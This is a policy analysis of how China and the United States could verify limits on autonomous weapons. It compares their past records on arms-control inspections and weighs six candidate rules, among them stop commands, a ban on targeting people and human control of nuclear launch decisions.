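Investigators can examine wreckage and video without cooperation from the suspected state. For example, a drone with no radio receiver might hit a moving truck 30 kilometres from its launch site. Stored coordinates could not explain the hit, because the truck was somewhere else when the drone took off. An operator could not have locked on before launch, because the truck was out of sight, or by radio after launch, because the drone had no receiver. If investigators could also rule out a fibre-optic cable and a soldier nearby marking the truck with a laser, the remaining explanation would be that software found the truck.

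The same hit by a drone with a receiver would prove much less. The operator might have locked on to the truck seconds before jamming cut the link, and the wreckage would look the same whether the operator or the software had chosen the target.

Besides the timing of attacks, Kallenborn lists flight logs and the size of a swarm as clues. Drones that follow programmed routes can also look coordinated, so a large swarm is a clue only if the drones also adapt to unexpected events.

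The most detailed public case dates from 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone with no control antenna exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first civilian deaths from such a weapon that Ukraine has documented. As evidence of AI control, Meduza reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and that investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wrecks. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could view the terrain images it used for navigation. They said they could also tell from its code which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

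This is much better evidence than investigators had in an earlier case. A 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone like this but acknowledged that Turkish systems could be used that way.

Even so, the Zaporizhzhia findings come from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones of this kind, but the published article does not show the wreck of the one that killed the three civilians. The investigators were also lucky that some of the drones failed to explode and that Russia had not encrypted the software. Kallenborn warns that sophisticated military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and the published findings give Russia a reason to build drones that do.

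Forensics established how the drone worked, and the terrain pictures might show where its operators sent it, but neither settles the legal question of what counts as "the target". Ukrainian officials believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks out something there, such as a propane tank. Under the expert group's 2026 description, a weapon is not autonomous if people have chosen the specific target. Russia could therefore argue that the drone was not autonomous because its officers had chosen the petrol station.

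### Secrecy and partial checks

Armies may reject even checks that would work technically. Rival engineers who could read a drone's targeting software would learn which shapes and heat patterns it detects, and could design decoys and camouflage to defeat it. Unlike inspecting a missile silo, inspecting software may therefore make the weapon less effective, and the more useful the weapon, the more its owner has to lose. Baker and colleagues observe that states have historically accepted verification only when it did not leak information that created serious security risks. Altmann, who supports a ban, agrees that armed forces would find software inspections much too intrusive. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for ways to change that.

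Arms control has been moving away from independent verification. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Draft Protocol VI would add one more agreement without independent verification. Verification would also be difficult in practice, even where governments are willing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

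Supporters of a ban reply that checks need not be perfect. Gubrud argues that a reasonable chance of exposure would make cheating unattractive, because the military benefits of autonomous weapons are uncertain. Small chances of exposure also add up, so an army could hardly use such weapons routinely without being found out. If each forbidden attack had a 2 percent chance of leaving conclusive evidence, such as an unexploded drone with readable software, the chance of exposure would be 18 percent after ten attacks and 87 percent after a hundred.

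The calculation assumes that the chance of exposure in each attack is independent of the others. If every drone encrypts its data, the chance falls for all of them at once. The calculation also counts attacks but ignores their timing, and a state planning one massive strike would not mind exposure the next morning. Partial checks can therefore deter habitual use of forbidden weapons in a long war much better than they can deter a surprise attack by a state that thinks it can win quickly.

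For checks to deter violations, exposure must also have consequences for the violator. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia became public in August 2026, and in November Russia still helped to keep the word "negotiate" out of the Geneva mandate. No treaty prohibited what Russia had done, so the case is not a fair test of deterrence. Cluster munitions are a closer comparison. Wan and colleagues believe that the 2008 ban has done real damage to users' reputations, yet Russia and Ukraine, neither of which joined it, have both used the weapons openly. The protocol on blinding lasers has held without inspectors, but armies had little use for such weapons. The evidence supports little more than Kallenborn's expectation that post-strike checks would deter particularly egregious uses and support norms. Kallenborn does not claim that they would stop autonomous weapons altogether.

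Governments could research verification without first agreeing on a treaty. Altmann suggests that engineers test glass boxes in simulations and that states then run joint hardware trials, as Britain and Norway did when they practised verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads. Armies could also start voluntarily sealing records of their remotely controlled strikes, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States set up a verification project in one of its national laboratories, mainly for treaties on powerful AI, and consider working with similar projects abroad. Such a project could also work on verifying limits on weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, which make up most of the small drones now in use. Altmann has only a rough scheme for these weapons.

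## China's record on inspection and transparency

No known Chinese paper on autonomous weapons proposes inspections. In its November 2025 working paper, China only encouraged countries to improve their own "control capacities" over conventional weapons. China accepts frequent inspections under the chemical weapons ban, and it wants a verification system for biological weapons. But it refuses to discuss limits on its nuclear arsenal with the United States and Russia, and the space weapons treaty it drafted with Russia leaves verification for later. The American record is just as uneven. Russian inspectors visited US missile bases for decades, but Washington rejected the verification system for biological weapons and has left several agreements that relied on outside checks.

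### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to declare its chemical weapons, the sites that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals. Parties must also destroy their stocks and production plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the declarations, and *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle, 2007) describes the rules for confirming the destruction.

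China has been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention from the start. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian plants, and claims that no other party has received as many. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons keeps its own records, so a false figure would be easy to expose. The other 193 inspections probably include many at places where Japanese troops abandoned chemical shells in the Second World War. China has its own reason to want inspectors there, because Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the shells.

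All of this concerns sites that China declared or wanted inspected. The convention also lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice anywhere on another party's territory, but no party has ever done so. So nobody knows whether China would open an undeclared military site, which checking a drone depot might require. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023 while inspectors watched, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

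The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its parties spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets.

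In the white paper, China calls for a legally binding protocol to the biological convention "with an effective verification mechanism". Supporting the protocol has carried little risk for China while the United States has blocked it, much like supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons. The US position could change. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, though he did not explain how it would work.

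### The test ban and who may call for an inspection

In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and the search found none. The episode probably hardened China's views on inspections based on another country's intelligence.

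Those views shaped the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China wanted any on-site inspection to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, while the United States wanted a simple majority. China also opposed inspections based on national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors). They compromised on 30 votes, and the treaty lets a party support a request with its own intelligence if it gathered the information lawfully. China was therefore willing to accept inspectors at its nuclear test site if a rival could not send them on its own authority.

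Inspectors cannot yet visit sites in China under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because the treaty has not entered into force. It still needs ratification by China and the United States, among others, and the US Senate voted against it in 1999. The treaty's monitoring network is already operating, and China contributes to it. According to the white paper, five radionuclide and seismic stations in China have been certified since December 2016, and a station in Kunming that detects low-frequency sound was certified in August 2025.

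In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the head of the treaty organisation said its network had not detected anything consistent with a nuclear test explosion. An on-site inspection soon after the alleged test might have settled the matter, but neither government could ask for one. In October, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, said the consensus against testing "must not be challenged", according to China Daily. China has not said when it will ratify the treaty.

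### Refusing three-way nuclear talks

In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join the United States and Russia in talks on nuclear limits. Fu Cong, Sun's predecessor, replied in July that China would gladly join at once if the Americans cut their arsenal to China's size, but that this was not going to happen. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* put the stockpiles at about 6,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, including retired ones, and roughly 300 for China. In October another Chinese diplomat, Geng Shuang, said at the UN that China would "never" take part in three-way talks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks*.

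Fu did offer to discuss strategic stability and reducing nuclear risks among the five permanent members of the Security Council. China also held arms control consultations with the United States in November 2023, the first in nearly five years, when Sun met his American counterpart in Washington. Those consultations involved no limits or inspections. China suspended them in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

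The suspension matters more for autonomous weapons than the refusal of three-way talks does. Any system of mutual checks needs regular contact, and disputes are most likely to interrupt that contact when each side most wants to know what the other is doing. Russia similarly suspended its participation in New START in 2023 over American support for Ukraine.

### Openness about intentions

In the white paper, China says that each country should decide voluntarily how open to be about its nuclear weapons, and that transparency "in intentions and policies" has the most practical significance. It describes its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical measure of transparency. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust 2025), the Union of Concerned Scientists' China analyst says more detailed transparency about the arsenal was never likely.

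In June 1998, China and the United States promised not to aim their nuclear weapons at each other. The two governments have therefore already accepted a mutual limit on a setting inside a weapon. But the promise required them to give up almost nothing, since crews can load new targets into a missile within minutes, and neither side could verify that the other was keeping it.

China demands stricter verification when it writes about weapons other than its own. It wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding" cuts first, and it supports an "internationally verifiable" ban on producing the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. China is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not announced that it has stopped producing these materials. In the United States, the Bush administration concluded in 2004 that nobody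 could verify such a ban effectively, and in 2006 it proposed a text without inspections. The Obama administration returned to supporting a verifiable treaty in 2009.

In the white paper's passage on military AI, China asks for human control, human responsibility, quality control and ethics education, but not for declarations, data exchanges or inspections.

### Why openness may cost the weaker side more

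Chinese strategists have long treated secrecy about the number and location of missiles as a form of protection, because equal openness would threaten the ability of a country with a smaller arsenal to retaliate. If one country had 1,500 missiles ready to launch, its rival had 100, and each knew where 90 percent of the other's missiles were, a surprise attack that destroyed every located missile would leave the larger arsenal with 150 missiles or the smaller one with 10. Only the country with the larger arsenal could hope to shoot down the missiles its rival had left.

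Remote monitoring raises a related problem because the country with better satellites sees more. Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* argues that China will not accept meaningful limits in space unless it can verify them independently, so the limits that are possible depend on what the least capable major power can verify. The same concern would explain why China prefers international inspectors to American intelligence.

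The argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Outside estimates of China's stockpile had doubled to about 600 warheads by 2025, and China operates hundreds of reconnaissance satellites. Limits also need not reveal where every missile is. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged numbers and visited bases but did not report the positions of submarines at sea. Some Chinese specialists have favoured joining trilateral arms control, including Tong Zhao in "The Case for China's Participation in Trilateral Arms Control" (in Santoro, Arbatov and Zhao, *Trilateral Arms Control?*, 2020).

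The argument that inspection hurts the weaker side also applies poorly to autonomous weapons, because it is unclear which side is weaker. China leads in small drones, so counting them might embarrass the United States more, while the United States appears to lead in AI-assisted targeting. Each would lose by showing the other its targeting software. Either country could therefore fairly refuse to have its code inspected.

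### The draft treaty on space weapons

In 2008, China and Russia submitted a draft treaty against space weapons to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. Their revised draft, the *Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (2014), would bar parties from placing weapons in space or using force against one another's satellites. Article V recognises a need for verification, "which may form the subject of an additional protocol". Until a protocol is agreed, parties could take voluntary steps to build confidence.

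A party that suspected a breach could ask for an explanation, then request consultations, and then take its evidence to the treaty's executive organisation, which could refer the dispute to the UN. Nobody would have a right to inspect a satellite before launch. The treaty would not take effect until all five permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it, so if the United States refused, Russia and China would not be bound either.

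In its *Analysis of a Draft Treaty on Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2008), the United States objected to signing a treaty whose essential provisions would be negotiated afterwards. It also pointed out that the draft did not restrict ground-based anti-satellite weapons, so it could be read as permitting China's January 2007 test, in which a missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite. And because a party could develop, build and store space weapons on Earth, it could put them into orbit soon after deciding to leave the treaty. Arms controllers call this "breakout", and an army that kept forbidden drone software on a server could do the same.

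These are good objections, but verification was not the real obstacle in 2008. In the same analysis, the United States wrote that it had opposed any new limits on military uses of space for thirty years, and that nobody could devise an effectively verifiable ban on space weapons or ground-based anti-satellite weapons. It was demanding a verification system that it believed to be impossible. It had taken a similar position in 1990, when, according to NTI's *PAROS Treaty*, it declared that it had found no practical space arms control measures suitable for multilateral talks. However, New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* notes that President Carter tried to agree limits on anti-satellite weapons with Moscow in the late 1970s.

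In September 2015, China's delegate replied at the Conference on Disarmament that verification could wait. UN Geneva's summary, *Conference on Disarmament Hears from the Chairman-Designate of the First Committee* (2015), reports the delegate as saying that the treaty was aimed at actions and not at weapons themselves, and that inspections "were not a necessary condition" for its effectiveness. The American delegate answered that the United States could not support leaving verification to later protocols.

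In *PPWT*, an undated presentation, Liu, a director in the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, called verification "not indispensable to a treaty" and cited the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as proof. The second example undermines the point, because China argues that the biological convention needs a verification protocol. Liu argues more convincingly that starting negotiations could create the conditions for verification. Still, China's approach conflicts with a principle that the General Assembly endorsed in 1988, reproduced in UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), that negotiators should address verification "at the outset and at every stage".

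The dispute has hardened since. In 2018, AFP's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* reported that a senior American official had called the draft "hollow and hypocritical". In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and sponsored a General Assembly resolution asking others to do the same. Other countries could check this limit relatively easily, because such tests scatter debris that radars can track. The resolution passed by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia against. Each side's proposal mostly spared its own programmes, since China's draft left out ground-launched missiles and the American resolution left out weapons in orbit.

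On 15 September 2026 the US military confirmed for the first time that it had deployed weapons in orbit, according to The News International's *Russia proposes plan to prevent space arms race after US weapons admission* (2026). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, used the admission in his argument to the First Committee on 21 October. Xinhua reports that Li called the draft the only proposal for a legal instrument on space arms control, welcomed suggestions for improving it, and argued that voluntary rules had failed to keep weapons out of space. In the talks on autonomous weapons, however, China would leave most such weapons to measures that each country chooses for itself, which are no stronger than voluntary rules.

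On 5 December Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to conceal it. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) also reports that the US Air Force secretary confirmed American weapons tests in space. If Paparo is right, China has tested the kind of weapon that its own draft would keep out of orbit. The public cannot check the accusation, and the draft would not give it a way to do so.

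### American inspections and withdrawals

The United States has accepted far more intrusive checks on its own forces than China has. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first to require cuts in nuclear arsenals under intrusive verification, as Tosaki points out in *Nuclear arms control in a post-INF Treaty period*. Soviet and later Russian inspectors were stationed outside a missile plant in Utah for years, and American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian plant. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

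The United States has also withdrawn from agreements with working checks. It left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. In November 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph one another's territory from the air, after accusing Russia of restricting flights. Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty, by contrast, had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, by Topychkanov and Davis, dates the American withdrawal from that treaty to 2 August 2019 and gives alleged Russian violations as the main reason. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the banned missiles.

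In the white paper, China blames "a certain country" for leaving that treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but does not mention the Russian violations that Washington alleged or its own refusal to accept similar limits. The complaint still has some force, because a Chinese official asked to admit inspectors in exchange for access to American sites could reasonably doubt that the next president would honour the agreement.

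### When each side has let inspectors in

China is secretive about its nuclear forces, but it has accepted foreign inspections of its conventional forces in at least one case. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limited soldiers and large equipment within 100 kilometres of their borders and provided for data exchanges and mutual inspections. Inspectors can count soldiers and large equipment, and the countries were on good terms.

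China has agreed to inspection mainly when an international body carries it out, the same rules apply to the other major powers, and China says it does not want the weapon. It has resisted checks that a rival could start alone or that would expose forces it relies on for deterrence. The United States has been more willing to let a rival's inspectors into military sites, but mostly when the rival had an arsenal of similar size and gave it equal access in return. The United States refused when it thought inspections would reveal more about its own activities than it would learn about others', as with its drug companies and its satellites.

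Targeting software meets few of these conditions. Both armies want it, no international body has experience inspecting it, and it cannot be counted like border troops. Both governments could more easily accept inspections under a ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics China lists, since neither is known to have such a weapon, but inspectors would have almost nothing to inspect.

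## Which limits both sides could accept and check

In November 2024 the presidents of China and the United States affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither government can check whether the other complies. Rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft would be much easier to check, because each side could see a breach on its own radar, but the two governments have not agreed on any. Limits on what autonomous weapons may attack, or for how long, are the hardest to achieve, because the governments' texts on them conflict and an army could drop such a limit within a day without its rival noticing.

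Six possible rules cover the main proposals:

1. Neither country may develop, make or use a weapon that has all five of the characteristics China listed in 2022.
2. Every autonomous weapon must obey a command to stop, and must end its attack within a time and an area fixed before launch.
3. No autonomous weapon may take people as its targets, though vehicles, ships, aircraft and other equipment remain lawful targets.
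4. Only a person may decide to use a nuclear weapon.
5. Uncrewed ships and aircraft must follow agreed rules when they meet the other side's forces, and each government must announce large deployments and answer a hotline.
6. Each government must tell the other how it reviews and tests its autonomous weapons.

### A ban on weapons with all five characteristics

China devised this rule, but even its 2022 working paper said only that governments "could consider" working towards a legal instrument. The United States has little reason to object to the substance, because the draft articles it sponsors would already rule out weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and control, including any weapon with all five characteristics. American officials object to new treaty law, so they would find a joint declaration by the two presidents easier to accept than a protocol.

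In peacetime, a rival could observe almost nothing that would show whether the other side was keeping these limits. After an attack, investigators might find a wreck with no receiver for a stop command and software that had changed itself in flight, and the identities of the victims would show whether the weapon had attacked indiscriminately. A party that wanted to break the limits could remove a stop command in an afternoon. Developing software that learns during an attack and exceeds its makers' expectations would probably take years, and the resulting weapon would threaten its owner's troops.

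Critics reasonably argue that a ban nobody would break is worthless. International law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and Kania warned in 2018 that a narrow ban would implicitly approve everything outside it. The expert group also has only 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, so time spent on weapons that do not exist would leave less for drones whose control links are jammed.

Supporters can reply that an easy ban gives governments shared definitions and practice in dealing with each other. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and nuclear tests in Antarctica, where governments had little use for them, and let parties inspect one another's stations. American teams visited Soviet stations there in 1964, more than twenty years before the Soviet Union let American inspectors into its missile sites.

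The 1972 ban on biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent. President Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969, partly because American officials thought they had little military use, and governments agreed to the ban without providing for inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, so the prediction that no government would break the ban was wrong.

The main gain from a ban based on the five characteristics would be agreed definitions. To ban weapons that nobody can stop, the two governments would have to settle whether a timer or an empty battery counts as a way of stopping one, and they could reuse the answer in a rule on stop commands. Officials would gain practice only if the ban gave them something to do, such as meeting every year to explain how people can stop each new weapon. The critics would be right about a ban that produced neither definitions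 nor practice, and both governments could cite it as a reason to accept no further limits.

### A stop command with limits on time and area

On paper, China and the United States have each accepted a different half of this rule. China wrote in 2022 that for an autonomous weapon to be acceptable, people must be able to suspend it "at any time", but in September 2026 its delegate asked the expert group to cut the limits on duration and area. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to stay within the time and area their commander intended, but does not require a stop command.

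Both governments may be moving away from even these halves. China now wants developers to build in deactivation only "as needed". In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and said it expected software agents to help with "kill chain execution", according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The update to the directive that President Trump ordered in June might keep the time and area requirement, but nobody outside the Pentagon can count on that yet.

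The rule also needs an exception for jamming, since no command can reach a drone that has lost its link. A workable version would require a weapon to obey a stop command while it has a link and, if it loses the link, to shut itself down when it reaches its time limit or the edge of its permitted area.

Limits on both flight time and area are necessary. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes can end up anywhere within 50 kilometres of its launch point, a circle of about 7,850 square kilometres. If it must also stay within 5 kilometres of a chosen point, the circle shrinks to about 79 square kilometres, small enough for an officer to know something about who is in it.

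Outsiders could check very little of this in advance, because an owner could change the timer after any demonstration. Batteries are a little easier to check, because an inspector can weigh one and estimate the longest possible flight, but this works only for small electric drones. After a strike, investigators could compare the hit with a sealed mission file, if both governments had agreed to keep such files.

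An army could break out of an agreement in about a working day. Ten technicians, each taking five minutes per drone, could remove the limits from 1,000 drones in eight hours and twenty minutes.

### A ban on autonomous attacks on people

Neither government has proposed this rule, but both already draw the distinction it depends on. China asked the expert group in 2022 to distinguish "anti-equipment" from "anti-personnel" autonomous weapons. It did not say that armies should treat them differently, and its delegates have not endorsed the ban that the Red Cross wants. The Pentagon's directive does treat them differently. It exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if they fire only at equipment, but allows weapons that target people if they pass the review. Neither country has joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

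How much an army would give up under the ban depends on the war it expects to fight. Russia and Ukraine would give up a great deal, because their infantry face each other across fields and tree lines. In a war over Taiwan, most targets for autonomous weapons would be ships, aircraft, missile launchers and radars, which the ban would still allow them to attack. The exceptions would be troops landing on a beach and fighting in cities, and planners on either side might not want to give up a weapon for use against them. Even so, China and the United States could probably accept the ban more easily than most armies at war today.

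The side under attack would be the main observer. If it recovered a wreck with unencrypted software, as Ukraine did in 2026, its experts might be able to tell what the drone had been trained to attack. Warheads are a weaker clue, because although a drone meant for tanks usually carries an armour-piercing charge and one meant for people carries a fragmentation charge, fragments also wreck radar antennas. Attacks on people on foot in open country by drones with no link to an operator would be better evidence than warheads, especially if they recurred.

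An army could explain away many deaths by saying that its drone had aimed at the victims' truck. It could also abandon the limit quickly, because recognising people is one of the most common tasks in computer vision, and cars and doorbells already do it. Soldiers could load the software onto each drone in minutes, and a rival would have no warning before the first attacks.

Still, this rule has an advantage over the stop command, since governments can agree on what a person is without settling what "control" means.

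### A human decision for any nuclear use

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The nuclear statement is one sentence long, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The two leaders also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

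American officials had wanted such a statement for some time. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep people in control, and in May 2024 a State Department official urged China and Russia to make the same promise. According to GZERO Media, a White House technology official said that summer that all countries should make it, and the White House had by then disclosed that China refused to. In September China declined to adopt the Seoul summit's text, which included the principle.

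Two months later Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the two sides "did not have this agreement at Woodside", the California town where the presidents had met a year earlier. He left it to China to explain what had changed. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and said the aim was to start from a "straightforward proposition" and build on it.

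The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The text China had declined in Seoul was broader, calling for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning their use. American policy in 2022 was also broader, committing to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. Under the Lima wording, if a president ordered a launch because software had misread satellite images as showing incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision.

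The sentence does not provide for verification. The presidents did not agree to exchange information about command systems, and neither government would let the other inspect them. A breach could stay hidden for years. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership, and the Western public learned of it only in the early 1990s. By most accounts a few officers remained part of the launch process, but American inspectors had no way to confirm that at the time.

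The limit that keeps nuclear launch decisions with humans may hold anyway, because leaders on both sides have a strong interest in keeping it. A president who let software decide would give up the most important power of the office, and the Chinese Communist Party is even less likely to share control of nuclear weapons with a machine. An army that wanted to break the limit would need years to build and test an automatic launch system, and would mainly gain assurance that it could retaliate after losing its leaders.

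Whether the present governments stand by the statement is less certain than it should be. Xi still leads China, and no Chinese official is known to have withdrawn it. Sullivan had no assurances from the incoming Trump administration. Congress declared in a December 2024 law that AI must not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions. But no known account of the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 repeats the Lima sentence:

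- In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) recorded agreement on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a much vaguer phrase.
- In September, the Chinese account said that AI "must be kept under human control", which Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reads as an echo of Lima.
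- In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's foreign ministry confirmed only part of Bessent's account. It said Xi had called for the two countries to keep the technology under human control, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

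Bessent's version is also broader and looser than the Lima sentence. A person who orders an offensive counts as a human involved in a major military action, so a swarm could choose every target in that offensive without breaking the agreement. The statement therefore limits nuclear weapons, which nobody planned to automate, more than drones, which both armies are automating. Even on nuclear weapons, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

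The two presidents could repeat the Lima sentence at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet again. Neither would have to give anything up. Adding the words "informing and carrying out" would require a concession, because both armies probably want AI to sort warning data.

### Rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft

The two armed forces already have rules for meetings between their crews. In 1998 their defence ministries set up regular talks on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Meeting in Qingdao in April 2014, the navies of 21 countries, including both, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It sets out how captains should signal to each other, and under it they should not aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar at the ships they meet. In November 2014 the two governments signed a memorandum on encounters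 at sea and in the air, and in September 2015 they added an annex on aircraft. The code and the memorandum are both voluntary.

The drafters wrote the rules for crewed ships and aircraft. Under the annex on aircraft, aircrew should avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", which has no meaning for a drone. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a crew, so lawyers disagree on whether an uncrewed vessel is one. Some rules, such as keeping a safe distance, could apply unchanged, but others depend on somebody on board being able to answer the radio. China and the United States have not published a joint text that settles how the rules apply to uncrewed vessels and aircraft.

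China and the United States have already had one dispute over an uncrewed craft. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was nearby, and China returned it five days later. Nobody was hurt, and the glider was unarmed. Two armed drones that treated each other's manoeuvres as attacks could do far more damage before anyone on either side noticed.

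New rules for uncrewed craft could set minimum distances, forbid them to aim fire-control radar at the other side, and fix what they do when they lose contact with their operators, such as turning away and holding fire. If each government told the other about that behaviour in advance, a captain who saw a drone suddenly turn away would know that it had probably lost contact. The captain could check all of these rules with the ship's own radar and cameras, without access to the drone's software. The captain would be at risk from any breach and would also be the first to see it.

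Either side could break such rules at once by flying too close, but the other would notice, and the first breach would bring little advantage. Their weakness is that they would lapse when a war began. They would prevent accidents but would not limit how many autonomous weapons either side had or how it used them in battle.

Chinese officials have given reasons both for and against encounter rules. China's 2021 paper on military AI warned of "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts", dangers that such rules address. But Chinese officials often say that the real problem is American patrols close to China. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace. On that view, rules that make patrols safer also make them easier to continue.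 The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, although the 2015 annex was in force. American officials reported far fewer after Biden and Xi met that November, so political relations seem to matter at least as much as the wording of the rules.

The two governments have also agreed on a kind of hotline. In September 2026 they announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in nearly identical texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear what counts as an incident. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds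 Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving either side's models, but it is unclear whether that includes a drone that fires by mistake.

A hotline also depends on someone answering it. Chinese officials did not take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Purges have probably made officers even more cautious. Advance notice avoids this problem because officials can send it when there is no crisis, after their superiors have approved it. China notified the United States before a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024,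 although no agreement between them required it.

### An exchange of review procedures and test standards

The clearest support for this rule is in China's 2022 paper, where China backed exchanges on reducing risk through "case studies, scenario workshop, practice exchanges". But China wants each country to choose its own measures, and in September 2026 its delegate called legal obligations an internal affair.

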